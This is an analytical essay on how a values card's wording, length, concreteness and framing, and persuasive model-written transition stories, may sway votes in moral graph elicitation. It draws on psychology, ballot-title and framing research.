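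Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that using needlessly long words backfires. In the first, he took excerpts from six personal statements by applicants to graduate programs in English literature. He replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable thesaurus entry, and made a milder version with a third of the replacements. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and said how confident they were. He combined these answers into a scale from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the most complex ones −2.1.

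Thesaurus words often don't quite fit, so the complex essays may simply have been worse. In another experiment, Oppenheimer took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced those of nine or more letters with shorter ones. A group of 85 students rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent, at 4.80 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.26 for the original. This suggests that mechanical substitution was not what lowered the ratings of the complex essays.

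He also used two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one more complex than the other. About half of the 39 readers knew that Descartes had written it, and the rest thought the author was anonymous. Those who knew rated his intelligence 6.5 after reading the simple translation and 5.6 after the complex one. The anonymous author received 4.7 and 4.0. Readers therefore rated the author much higher when they knew he was Descartes, but they gave lower ratings after the complex translation in both groups.

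Oppenheimer reports all three differences as significant at the 0.05 level, but ordinary two-sided tests on the published statistics give p-values of about 0.09 for the admissions essays, 0.06 for Descartes and 0.05 for the dissertation. All three differences point the same way, and the correlation between complexity and rejection in the admissions experiment is significant at that level. It is reasonable to believe that needlessly long words hurt an author somewhat, but the evidence is too weak to say precisely how much.

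The judgment was also about the author, and a reader can think a pompous writer has a good point. Values cards have no visible author to look down on. In the admissions experiment, readers were assessing an applicant, so they had a particular reason to resent padding.

### When obscurity helps and when it hurts

Vague buzzwords and long thesaurus words are both obscure, but they affect reading differently. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" reads smoothly, and the difficulty appears only when the reader asks what it means. The long words in Oppenheimer's complex essays slow the reader down in every line, but a reader who works out their ordinary meaning can see that simpler words would have done. Readers of the buzzwords never reach a plain meaning to compare them with, so they can go on supposing that there is a deep one.

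This suggests that people think less of a text when it is hard to read, but can think more of it when it reads smoothly and its meaning is hard to pin down. Experiments with fonts support this. In four studies, people found meaningless sentences less profound in a hard-to-read font than in an easy one. If readers generally took difficulty as a sign of depth, the hard-to-read font should have made the sentences seem more profound. Oppenheimer likewise found that people thought an author less intelligent when the font was hard to read.

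Readers' expectations can change how they judge difficult prose. Galak and Nelson, whose abstract appears in kitchen table math's *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013), made texts harder to process and varied what people believed about the source. In three studies, people rated difficult text as higher in quality if they thought the source aimed to inform than if they thought it aimed to entertain. This means that readers forgive or value difficulty more when they expect to be informed, not that informative writing does better for being difficult.

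Voters presumably take a values card as an attempt to inform, so they may tolerate some difficulty in it. Some may even expect wisdom to be hard to understand. Others think wise people speak simply, so they would hold the difficulty against the card. Oppenheimer found that people overcompensate when difficulty has an obvious and irrelevant cause, so voters who know that a card was badly translated may judge it more kindly than a well-written one.

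### Ease, beauty or presumed depth?

Ease of reading explains the results of Oppenheimer's admissions experiment well, since the difficulty of the essays statistically explained much of their lower ratings. The same analysis was inconclusive for Descartes. Ease of reading also fits the results for the mirrored sentences, which people judged about 11% faster than the paraphrases. But that time included both reading and deciding, so the difference may partly reflect how quickly people agree with a sentence they already find convincing.

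Rhyme is harder to explain, because the rhyming sayings were no easier to understand. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh first explained their result by the "Keats heuristic", a rule of thumb that equates beauty with truth, named after the poet's line "Beauty is truth, truth beauty". In their second study they favored ease of processing instead. The two explanations are compatible if the ease lies in how a rhyme sounds, and Schwarz (2023) argues that people draw on the same experience of easy processing to judge beauty and truth. But the students in the 1999 experiment didn't rate beauty, so the experiment can't show that they found the rhymes beautiful or that beauty persuaded them.

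The depth that readers presume a sentence has best explains the ratings of profundity. Ease of reading and accuracy can't explain them. People gave sentences like "Newborn babies require constant attention", which are easy to read and obviously true, an average of 1.44 out of 5. Random buzzwords scored far higher, though they are harder to understand and aren't true of anything. Motivational quotations scored highest. They use plain words and often a concrete image, and leave the reader to work out the lesson, so they are easy to read but also seem to have a further meaning.

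Which explanation matters for values cards therefore depends on what voters take "wiser" to mean. If they treat it like "truer", a smoothly worded card should have a small advantage. If they treat it like "more profound", the advantage could be larger, and a card might lose simply because its advice is obvious. For an exhausted new parent deciding whether to go out for the evening, remembering that newborn babies require constant attention may be wiser than not fearing the rain. But most people in the third study rated sentences like the one about newborns as not at all profound.

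## Do more specific or longer descriptions of a value win?

Two cards can also differ in how much detail they give. A more detailed card usually has more concrete words, makes more separate points and takes up more of the screen. If it wins a vote, any of these differences could be the reason, but it could also have won because it describes a better value.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To test concreteness alone, a researcher would replace general words with ones that are easier to picture, while keeping the number of points, length and vocabulary difficulty the same. But a concrete phrase usually covers fewer cases. If "signs of interest" becomes "eyes that light up", a parent who follows the new wording may overlook a child who is quietly absorbed.

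The number of points is even harder to isolate, because going from three points to six, for example, means either doubling the text or halving the average length of each point. A careful researcher would try both and make sure that the added points were as good as the old ones. Adding a point also changes the content, because it changes what a person would attend to, whereas splitting one point into two bullets changes only the presentation.

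To test length alone, the researcher would have to add words without adding points, detail or difficult vocabulary, so most of the added text would be padding. A lengthened card might then lose because it is tedious, which wouldn't show that readers dislike long cards that are worth reading.

### Concrete words

Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people find trivia more believable when it is worded concretely. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) describes their materials. One false statement credited Dickens with someone else's play. The concrete version said he "wrote" the play, and the abstract version said the play "is by" him. The two versions of each statement were about equally long and used equally common words, so the test isolated concreteness fairly well. With 46 participants, the effect was 0.48 standard deviations.

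Henderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, once in British and American classrooms and once online. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, neither reliably different from zero. The rewording was noticeable, since trained raters gave the concrete versions an average of 1.67 and the abstract ones 3.27 on a scale from 1 (most concrete) to 4 (most abstract). The original statements were in German, so translation may have made some difference. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, lists no other attempt.

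In the earlier calculation with fifteen voters and two equally good values, the concretely worded card would win a majority about 93% of the time if the effect were as large as in the original study, and about 61% of the time if it matched the average of the two replications. Even 61% is probably too high, because each participant's score was an average over dozens of statements, which cancels out much of the noise in a single judgment.

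### Detailed explanations

Those experiments changed little more than a verb. Adding real detail has a clearer effect, at least on how good an explanation seems. In one experiment, 61 people read a newspaper-style report of a landslide and rated three explanations of it. The abstract explanation mentioned a steep slope. The concrete one gave the angle, 37 degrees, and was similarly exact about the soil and the plants. The third added irrelevant facts, such as whether the plants were edible. Another 61 people did the same for a poor strawberry harvest.

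The concrete explanations scored about half a standard deviation higher than the abstract ones (0.47 for the landslide and 0.53 for the strawberries). Yet when asked directly about causes, people considered the steep slope at least as much a cause as the 37 degrees. The irrelevant facts did not lower the ratings, though the same people recognised that those facts had caused almost nothing.

The researchers then ran four simpler comparisons, each with a dozen short explanations. Participants rated them on a slider from poor to excellent.

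| What the more detailed version changed | Average rating with less detail | Average rating with more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact drinks in place of "an excessive amount of alcohol" | 67.3 | 77.1 |
| The name of the bar, which was irrelevant to the accident | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Irrelevant details in a new set of events | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| "Ethyl chloride" in place of a highly flammable material | 82.5 | 68.2 |

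Detail helped when readers could see how it related to the question, and hurt when a technical name obscured the point. Irrelevant detail lowered ratings in only one of the three experiments that included it. This suggests that making a values card more specific wins votes only if voters understand the details. For example, a card about honesty in medicine that cited a consent form by its official number would be more specific than one that mentioned whether the patient understands the treatment, but much less persuasive to most people.

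Explanations usually concern a single past event, while a value has to guide choices that nobody has faced yet. The researchers suggest that an insurance agent might want every detail of a car accident, whereas a policy maker trying to prevent other accidents might prefer a more general explanation. Someone choosing a value is closer to the policy maker. But people may not switch so neatly between wanting detail and wanting generality. Aronowitz and Lombrozo point out in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation* that people often answer "why" with concrete stories, even though most theories hold that a good explanation leaves such details out.

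### Convincing but less probable

Detail can also make a claim more convincing while making it less likely to be true. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail fits the description of Linda, and people mistake that fit for probability.

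The conjunction fallacy applies when participants say whether a canonical card represents them, since each item on the card is another claim about them. It doesn't apply directly to votes on which value is wiser, since a value isn't true or false. Suppose each item on a card fits 90% of participants, independently of the others. A card with three items fits 73% of them completely, and a card with five items fits only 59%. If participants judged purely on accuracy, longer cards would get less approval. But a vivid fifth item may make participants feel that the whole card describes them better, even when one of the other four items is wrong.

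### More points

People sometimes treat the number of points as evidence without weighing any of them. Chaiken (1980) found that people who feel little involved in an issue tend to rely on simple decision rules, while those who feel more involved examine the arguments. One simple rule is that a long message must be a strong one. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in support of this rule. In that experiment, people apparently relying on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

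Petty and Cacioppo gave participants a message proposing a new graduation exam. They told some participants that it would start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, the number of arguments swayed the people who expected the exam in ten years, while the quality of the arguments swayed those who expected it the following year. For this second group, who had more at stake, extra strong arguments increased persuasion and extra weak ones reduced it.

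Participants rated a single policy on several nine-point scales, one of which ran from wise to foolish. That scale makes the experiment more relevant to values cards than most research on persuasion, though participants didn't compare two policies.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) notes that many later studies have confirmed that strong arguments matter more to involved people, but those studies reused Petty and Cacioppo's materials. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the "strong" arguments in this line of research mix how well an argument supports its conclusion with how desirable the outcome it describes is. Cards could easily mix the two as well. An item about a child's passions may win approval because passion is attractive, whether or not attending to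 it is good advice about homework.

Whether a weak item helps or hurts a card therefore depends on how carefully people vote. Earlier results on mixing strong and weak arguments had conflicted, so a later experiment varied the number of each separately. It supported the prediction that weak arguments can make strong ones less persuasive to highly involved readers. A careful voter might likewise think less of a good card with a silly fourth item, while a hurried voter might favor it for having four items rather than three.

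Participants in moral graph elicitation don't clearly belong to either group. Someone may care deeply about abortion but have little at stake in what a chatbot tells a stranger. The discipline card had four items and lost to the curiosity card, which had three, so a longer list doesn't guarantee a win.

### Longer answers from language models

People who train chatbots debate the effect of length most actively. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that both the people who supplied training data and the models that learned from them tended to pick longer answers in comparisons. Singhal and colleagues, for example, found that people's preference for an answer correlated with its length. Some researchers responded by correcting scores for length.

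A correlation of this kind doesn't prove that raters like length for its own sake, because longer answers often cover more of the question, and a rater who wants a complete answer will often pick the longer one. To separate the effect of length from that of completeness, researchers have to lengthen an answer without improving it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots. GPT-4o lengthened an answer to each question and then shortened the result, so both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair. Excluding ties and three-way splits, the majority preferred the longer answer in 30 of 89 pairs (33.7%). Four reward models, programs that score answers during a chatbot's training, scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time on average.

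People mostly favored the shorter answer, but not by much. The published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs. If raters judged independently and ties are ignored, this result would require only about 61% of individual votes to favor the shorter answer. Taking the majority vote on each pair makes a mild preference look stronger, as does turning votes into arrows in an elicitation tool.

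These raters also had reason to read closely, because they had to justify each choice in writing and the researchers warned that they would reject careless work. Petty and Cacioppo's findings suggest that such readers are less impressed by quantity alone than someone clicking through the third story of a session.

The researchers told GPT-4o to lengthen the answers and change nothing else, but their example suggests that it did not always do so. It expanded a 10-word sentence on the benefits of exercise to 41 words, adding jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. It also changed "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification". If the other pairs were similar, the longer answers also contained more facts, and their pompous style may have put readers off as much as their length.

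Another of their comparisons comes closer to the choice between a vague card and a specific one. GPT-4o wrote two answers of roughly equal length to each question, one that touched on many aspects in general terms and one that covered the most relevant aspect in depth. Reward models chose the broad answer about 61% of the time, and the human raters chose it far less often. This is encouraging, but the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. The questions were also about language processing research, where readers expect precision.

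People cared more about layout than length. They preferred answers formatted as lists about as strongly as the reward models did, which chose them 89.5% of the time. Every values card has a list, so this preference should not favor one card over another. The gap between people and models over length matters more for anyone who wants to use a language model in place of human voters, because the model may favor long cards that people would find tiresome.

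### When specificity is the point

Treating specificity as a source of bias may be a mistake. Klingefjord and colleagues designed values cards to be specific because they think readers learn very little from single words such as "freedom" and "authenticity". They criticise a publicly drafted principle under which a model should pick the response with "the most good qualities". Nobody could use that principle to decide between two answers. A voter who prefers a card because it gives usable guidance has noticed a real advantage, and a tool that cancelled out this preference would make the moral graph worse.

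Charles Taylor's philosophy raises a deeper difficulty. As Klingefjord and colleagues present him, people use their values as a language for evaluating options, so that one seems noble and another drab. Taylor also argued that putting a value into words partly shapes it. For example, a woman might feel uneasy about how seldom she visits her father. If she describes the problem as a lack of gratitude, she may start to notice what he did for her, whereas calling it neglect may lead her to notice how lonely he is. Each description somewhat changes how she cares about the situation, so it would be odd to call them two presentations of one value.

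Even so, some wordings are more legitimate than others. Taylor thought that a description could distort what somebody cares about, and that the person could come to recognise this. Not every extra word on a card shapes the value either, because only some words would lead a person to look for something new.

### Two cards for honesty

Klingefjord and colleagues print three cards to show how differently people can understand honesty. The first is about matching one's claims to the evidence, the second, titled "Honest Exchange", is about being understood, and the third is about speaking in line with one's feelings. Suppose "Honest Exchange" competes with an invented card called "Honesty", with the summary "Be honest with people" and two items, "words that are true" and "chances to be open".

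| Words in the list on "Honest Exchange" | Would they change what a person attends to? |
|---|---|
| "precise phrasings of my message" | Yes. The person would check how a true sentence might be misheard. |
| "so we can engage with my actual intended meaning" | Mostly not. This is the reason for being precise. |
| "details that paint a full picture" | Yes. The person would look for what a true answer leaves out. |
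| "and do justice to the intricacies of the topic" | No. This is the full picture again, in grander words. |
| "opportunities to acknowledge the limits of my own knowledge" | Yes. The person would look for moments to admit ignorance. |
| "or perspective" | Perhaps. Someone can know all the facts and still see only one side. |
| "openings I can create for my conversation partner" | Yes. The person would also think about what the other has to contribute. |

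The two phrases that add little or nothing to the guidance make up 18 of the list's 54 words, a third of the text.

Taylor's argument gives some reason to keep the first of those phrases. Someone who is precise in order to be understood will avoid a technically accurate but misleading sentence that someone who simply values precision might be proud of. The phrase about intricacies is harder to defend, since it would not change the behavior of anyone already trying to give a full picture.

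A tool's designers could pair the vague card with the full version of "Honest Exchange" for some voters and with the shortened version for others. If both versions did equally well, the extra 18 words would probably not explain the win. If the full version did clearly better, voters would be responding partly to words that hardly change the advice.

The vague card has an advantage too, because each voter can read into it the kind of honesty they like best. It also covers telling the truth, which no item on the specific card, "Honest Exchange", does. A skilled liar could phrase a lie precisely, fill in the details, admit to not knowing everything and invite the other person to respond. Someone who chose by "Honest Exchange" might still need plain honesty when tempted to lie, so "Honest Exchange" would not be the wiser value in that context by Klingefjord and colleagues' definition. Many voters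 would probably choose it anyway, assuming that anyone so careful about honesty must already be telling the truth.

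## Does describing the same moral choice differently change the verdict?

People may also judge a choice differently when its description emphasizes a different part of it. Diverting a runaway trolley can be described as saving five people or as killing one, and a rule can be described as protecting one thing or as forbidding another. Psychologists call it a framing effect when a new description of the same facts or options changes people's judgment. Framing studies resemble values cards more closely than studies of fonts or rhyme do, because participants in framing studies judge moral options and often choose between two of them.

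### Lives saved and lives lost

Valence framing means describing the same outcomes as either gains or losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, an outbreak threatens 600 lives. Some participants choose between a program that will save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people will die under the first program, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The first program's result is the same in both versions, but 72% of participants favored it when it was described in terms of lives saved, compared with 22% when it was described in terms of deaths.

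*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 109 articles on how favorable or unfavorable wording affects moral judgments, covering 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. In experiments where each person saw only one version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read the favorable description will rate the option higher than a randomly chosen person who read the unfavorable one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if framing made no difference.

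Published studies probably overstate the effect. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies with weak results were largely missing and that a suspicious number of results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They applied a standard correction, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results lie evenly around the average. Adding 93 studies lowered the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations, which reduces the 64% to about 56%.

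The average effect did not differ significantly between online and in-person settings (0.50 for both), between students and others (0.52 and 0.46), or between scenarios that put lives at risk and those that didn't (0.51 and 0.43). However, the original disease problem produced a significantly larger effect (0.55) than all other scenarios combined (0.46).

Most of those other scenarios were also versions of the disease problem, with a different catastrophe or number of lives. Of the 243 effects in this comparison, 116 came from the original problem, 91 from modified versions, and only 36 from anything else. The modified versions averaged 0.53, so the remaining 36 must have averaged well below 0.46, perhaps around 0.3, before any correction for missing studies. Values cards contain no gambles or death tolls, so these 36 effects are the better guide for them.

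Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that the two versions of such problems are equivalent. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved may suppose that a few of the others will survive too, which the version about 400 deaths rules out. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to show this case by case, and that the estimated size of the effect would stay the same even if they did. But a difference in meaning would affect how an elicitation tool should handle the effect, since a voter who responds to real information on a card is not making a mistake.

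### Giving different reasons

Moral reframing, which the psychologists Feinberg and Willer have studied, means changing the reasons given for a policy, but not the policy itself, to fit the values of the people one wants to persuade. For example, a campaigner for refugees might tell a patriotic audience that the country owes a home to interpreters who served beside its soldiers, without mentioning compassion.

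*The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations, calls the evidence mixed on whether such messages change behavior. That research covers moral appeals in general and measures what people do, so it provides little evidence about whether a tailored argument can make a value seem wiser.

Moral reframing would usually produce a different value on a values card, because the reasons are a large part of what a value is. Loyalty to interpreters and compassion for strangers direct attention to different people, so a system that merges duplicate cards should keep them separate. The decision is harder when a card's summary gives a reason that its list doesn't repeat. For example, if the list includes noticing who lacks shelter and who has nobody to turn to, a summary about national honor might win over some voters and put off others, though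 the list would still direct them to the same people.

### Titles on a ballot

Ballot measures, like values cards, have a short title above a longer text. Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann of Utah State University showed 828 people a measure on same-sex marriage under one of two titles. According to *State ballot questions and the power of wording* (The Journalist's Resource), about 39% voted yes when the title was "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% did when it was "Protect Marriage".

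The title mostly affected whether people voted at all. Few people who would have supported same-sex marriage under one title opposed it under the other, but more abstained. The effect was strong among people without a college education and small or absent among college graduates. Moral graph elicitation also lets people answer "not sure" instead of taking a side. A value with an unattractive title might therefore lose its majority without anyone being convinced that the rival is wiser, and this might happen mainly among less educated voters.

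The two titles were not equivalent descriptions, however. "Protect Marriage" leaves out the main point, that the measure would take a right away, so some readers may have misunderstood it rather than reacted to its tone. Something similar apparently happened with California's Proposition 58, whose ballot label began with "English Proficiency". Survey experiments found that many of its supporters didn't know it would reinstate bilingual education, and voters changed their positions when the researchers made this clear.

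Voters who already know about a measure depend less on its title. In 2008 California changed the title of Proposition 8 from "Limit on Marriage" to "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and Baptist Press reported that the measure's supporters sued unsuccessfully to change it back. A Field Poll tested both descriptions. Box Turtle Bulletin (2008), a blog that favored same-sex marriage, reported that wording mattered mainly among the 30% of likely voters who didn't already know about the measure. Of these, 58% opposed it when it was described as eliminating a right, and 42% when it was described as a limit on marriage.

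In a 2010 national survey experiment with about 6,100 people, researchers varied the wording of two ballot measures, one on same-sex marriage and one on public funding for abortion. They also showed some participants which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. The wording affected votes, but much less among people who saw the endorsements. In a smaller experiment in 2012, researchers gave people a link to the full text just below the summary, and only 6% clicked on it.

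This is only partly reassuring for moral graph elicitation. The list on a values card is already on the screen, so voters are more likely to read it than a law they have to click through to. But the values have no endorsements or campaigns behind them, and most voters will see a card's exact wording for the first time, like the Californians who had not heard of Proposition 8.

Wording doesn't affect every ballot measure equally. *Voter experience and ballot language framing effects* (Rossier, 2021) reworded two measures. Support for one fell sharply, while the results for the other were inconclusive. The University of Florida's *Yes, No, or No Idea?* summarises a study of 40 fairly neutral items from real statewide elections, in which voters with little information relied on their feelings, including their sense of how well they understood the text. A clumsy title might therefore hurt a card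 even without a positive or negative slant.

Real campaigns seldom isolate the effect of a title. In 2026 California's attorney general retitled Proposition 39, a voter ID measure. The original title described it as adding identity and citizenship checks, and the new one is "Prohibits Citizens from Voting Unless They Present Government-Issued Identification". A court ruled the new title "sufficient", according to Hoover Institution's *Proposition Lab*. In March, before the change, registered voters were split 44% to 45% in a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California’s proposed billionaire tax gains majority support in new poll* (2026). By September, likely voters who read the new title opposed the measure by 52% to 39%, according to San Jose Inside's *Poll Reports Voter Support for CA Billionaire Tax Is Slipping* (2026).

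The new title may not explain the whole change, because the September poll surveyed a different group and also named the measure's main backers and opponents. One of the polling institute's directors thought opponents had succeeded in linking the measure to President Trump's agenda. The experiments are better evidence, even though nothing was at stake in them.

### Does framing make moral judgments unreliable?

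The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who later co-wrote the 2021 meta-analysis, argued in 2008 that people should not trust a moral intuition on its own if framing can change it. Diverting the trolley is the same act whether the description mentions killing one person or saving five, so it can't be wrong under one description and permissible under the other. Someone whose answer depends on the description must therefore be mistaken in one of the two cases. Since framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances, and we ought to know this, he concludes that intuitions formed in those circumstances need support from an argument.

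If he is right, moral graph elicitation has a problem. Voters judge whether a person became wiser, and they aren't asked to justify their answers. Two cards with the same content can't differ in wisdom, so a vote that depends on which card people see is unreliable in his sense.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that the answer depends on how often framing determines people's judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if it has a 45% chance of being false. To estimate the actual risk, she compares the share of people who make a given judgment under each frame. If 90% call an act right under one frame and 20% do under another, she infers that 70 people in 100 would have answered differently if the frame had been switched.

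Most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey were much smaller. In one experiment, a man lies to sell a car that he knows may break down. When participants read first about a lie to a stranger and later about a lie to a friend, 88% judged the lie to the friend worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. She estimates that 78% of people would have given the same judgment in either order, and the average across the effects she reviewed was about 80%. She tentatively considers this good enough, at least as a starting point.

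All but four of the significant effects in her survey came from changing the order of the cases rather than their wording. The other four, with gaps of 25 to 34 percentage points, came from changing whether the person facing the dilemma was "you" or a named character. She argues that this change may be morally relevant, since people know more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's. She also leaves out the disease problem, because participants choose a program in it rather than evaluate one morally. By her method, its 50-point gap would mean that framing determined half of the choices.

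McDonald and colleagues object that comparing two groups shows only the net change, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. A gap of 20 points could mean that 20 people in 100 would switch one way, or that 30 would switch one way and 10 the other. An experiment in Demaree-Cotton's own survey suggests that this can happen. Participants said whether a man must shoot one captive to save others. When the scenario called the man "you" instead of "Jim", agreement fell from 53% to 19% among non-philosophers but rose from 9% to 36% among philosophers. Pooling philosophers with non-philosophers would have shown a smaller effect than either group showed separately.

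To count how many people change their verdict between frames, researchers have to show both frames to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. This design has a weakness too, because participants may notice the repetition and try to be consistent.

Demaree-Cotton herself also worries that several frames may act on one judgment. Someone voting on values reads two titles, two summaries and two lists, along with a story that may frame the change as an escape or a loss. If three of these each had an independent 20% chance of determining the answer, the chance that at least one did would be 49%, so 80% reliability for each frame doesn't guarantee 80% reliability for the judgment. The frames may well overlap, though, and nobody had tested how frames combine when she wrote.

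However, she expects framing to matter less when people have strong attitudes or feel personally involved, as research outside morality suggests. Many participants in the abortion scenario probably had strong attitudes about abortion. But they were choosing between two values that somebody sincerely held, and a person can feel strongly about abortion without having decided whether informed autonomy is wiser than religious adherence.

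### When two values are nearly equal

To test both arguments, suppose a rewording changes support for value A by 20 points, and fifteen people then vote between A and B. The percentages in the last two columns assume that they vote independently.

| | Support for A, favorable wording | Support for A, unfavorable wording | Chance that A wins, favorable wording | Chance that A wins, unfavorable wording |
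|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B about equally wise | 60% | 40% | 79% | 21% |
| A clearly wiser | 90% | 70% | Almost 100% | 95% |

By Demaree-Cotton's estimate, 80% of voters in both rows would answer the same way under either wording. When A is clearly wiser, those voters are enough to keep the result from changing. When the values are close, their votes split almost evenly, so the other 20% decide the result. Her reply therefore works when one value is clearly wiser, but Sinnott-Armstrong's warning holds when the two are close.

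With more voters, the result would depend even more on the wording, because a larger sample removes only the luck of who happens to vote. If 500 people voted on the same pair, A would almost always win under the favorable wording and almost always lose under the unfavorable one.

A fair rewording may have less than a 20-point effect. The corrected estimate of 0.22 standard deviations is a gap of about 9 points around an even split, so A would win about 64% of the time under one wording and 36% under the other. The mistake also matters less when the values really are close, because the graph ranks one good value above another that is about as good, though a wrong arrow can also affect the ranking of other values.

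In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, a reply to the philosopher May, McDonald, Yin, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2019) argue that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if, as May estimated, it changes only a minority of them, and only slightly. That seems right for votes on close pairs of values.

### Protecting quiet or restricting noise

An invented value for the homework scenario illustrates such a rewording. The two versions of its card differ only in title and summary. Both list "sounds that break the child's concentration", "times of day when the house is calm" and "signs that the child is starting to settle".

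| | Protective version | Restrictive version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Protecting Quiet | Restricting Noise |
| Summary | Protect the quiet a child needs to become absorbed in something | Restrict the noise that stops a child becoming absorbed in something |

Both titles have two words and both summaries have eleven, so length can't explain a difference in votes. Unlike "Protect Marriage", neither version hides anything important. If only the list counts as the value, as Klingefjord holds, the two cards describe the same value. A stricter reader might object that the first summary suggests making a comfortable reading corner, while the second suggests switching off the television. The list supports both, but the summary affects which one a parent thinks of first.

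Experiments on ballot titles suggest that the protective version would probably do better, though some parents like firm rules and might prefer the restrictive one. The gap should be smaller than it was for same-sex marriage, because voters can check the list on the values card and would find the same advice in both versions. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a situation are morally relevant. A values card lists features of this kind, so voters might agree that a calm hour matters for homework whichever title they saw, and still differ over which card sounded wiser.

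The result would also depend on the card it is compared with. "Restricting Noise" should be at little disadvantage against "Forbidding Games", which is just as negative, but at a greater one against "Igniting Curiosity". Neutral titles are difficult to find, and Hastings and Cann doubt that any title can be entirely free of framing. "Noise and Quiet" comes fairly close, but it gives a parent no guidance on what to do.

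## Does a story about becoming wiser persuade people that the change was wise?

In moral graph elicitation, voters judge whether the narrator of a transition story became wiser. GPT-4 writes the story, and Klingefjord and colleagues prompt it to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A voter might therefore say yes because the story helped them see why one value is wiser, or only because it was convincing.

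### How the model writes a story

The system produces stories in the background while people take part. The model first groups values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another. It then takes two values from a group and answers a series of questions: what both values were really about, what became clearer about the old value, and how each thing the person used to attend to changed. It uses its answers to write a short first-person story. Voters never see the answers.

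These questions presuppose that the change was a gain. None of them covers whether the two values share a purpose or whether the person lost anything by switching. If the model groups two values badly, it will still write a story of growth about them, and only the voters can object.

In the published example, the narrator moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The story has eight sentences.

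| What the narrator says | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| I "used to believe" that discipline was the key to success | Hints that the belief was mistaken, before giving any reason |
| I pushed myself to keep routines, follow role models and achieve | Sets the scene, and makes discipline sound unpleasant |
| I often felt exhausted and uninspired | Gives a reason: discipline has a cost |
| I "realized something" while chatting with a friend about astronomy | Presupposes that the narrator learned something |
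| My eyes lit up and I studied for hours | Gives a reason: curiosity made a long effort easy |
| "There was no need for discipline or force" | Asserts the conclusion |
| Genuine curiosity was driving me | Credits curiosity with the effort |
| This "made me realize" that curiosity brings growth and achievement more enjoyably and sustainably | Presupposes that the conclusion is true |

The word "realize" matters because, unlike "believe", it implies that what follows is true. A voter who accepts the narrator's last sentence as written therefore accepts that the narrator learned something true. In the sixth sentence, the narrator goes further and simply claims not to need discipline any more, which is the team's own test for a wiser value.

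The two sentences that give reasons contain 32 of the story's 113 words. Both reasons are sensible, but they come from one adult with a hobby. The boy in the parenting scenario already spends hours enjoying his computer, and the parent's problem is that he doesn't enjoy homework. A story about curiosity getting someone through dull work would have been more relevant. The story also doesn't support the claim that curiosity is more sustainable, since the narrator describes only a few hours of enthusiasm.

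Voters never saw some of the model's better reasoning, because it was in the preparatory answers but not in the finished story. Those answers included the argument that people who are curious about a field often achieve great things in it, which voters could have weighed or disputed. They also included the claim that curiosity can be a stronger motive than "discipline alone", which leaves open the possibility that people need both.

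### Why stories persuade

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) attribute the persuasive effect of stories to "transportation", a state in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the plot. They suggest that transported readers raise fewer objections, experience the events almost as if they had lived them, and grow attached to the characters, whose beliefs then influence them more.

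In three of their experiments, students read a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a young girl to death at a shopping mall. Across the three, students who reported more absorption held beliefs closer to those the story implied, such as that violence is common and that psychiatric patients need supervision. They also thought better of the girl and her older sibling. In one of these experiments, 69 students reread the story and circled anything that rang false. The more absorbed half circled 4.13 passages on average, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed half. Students who generally enjoy thinking hard circled no more than the others.

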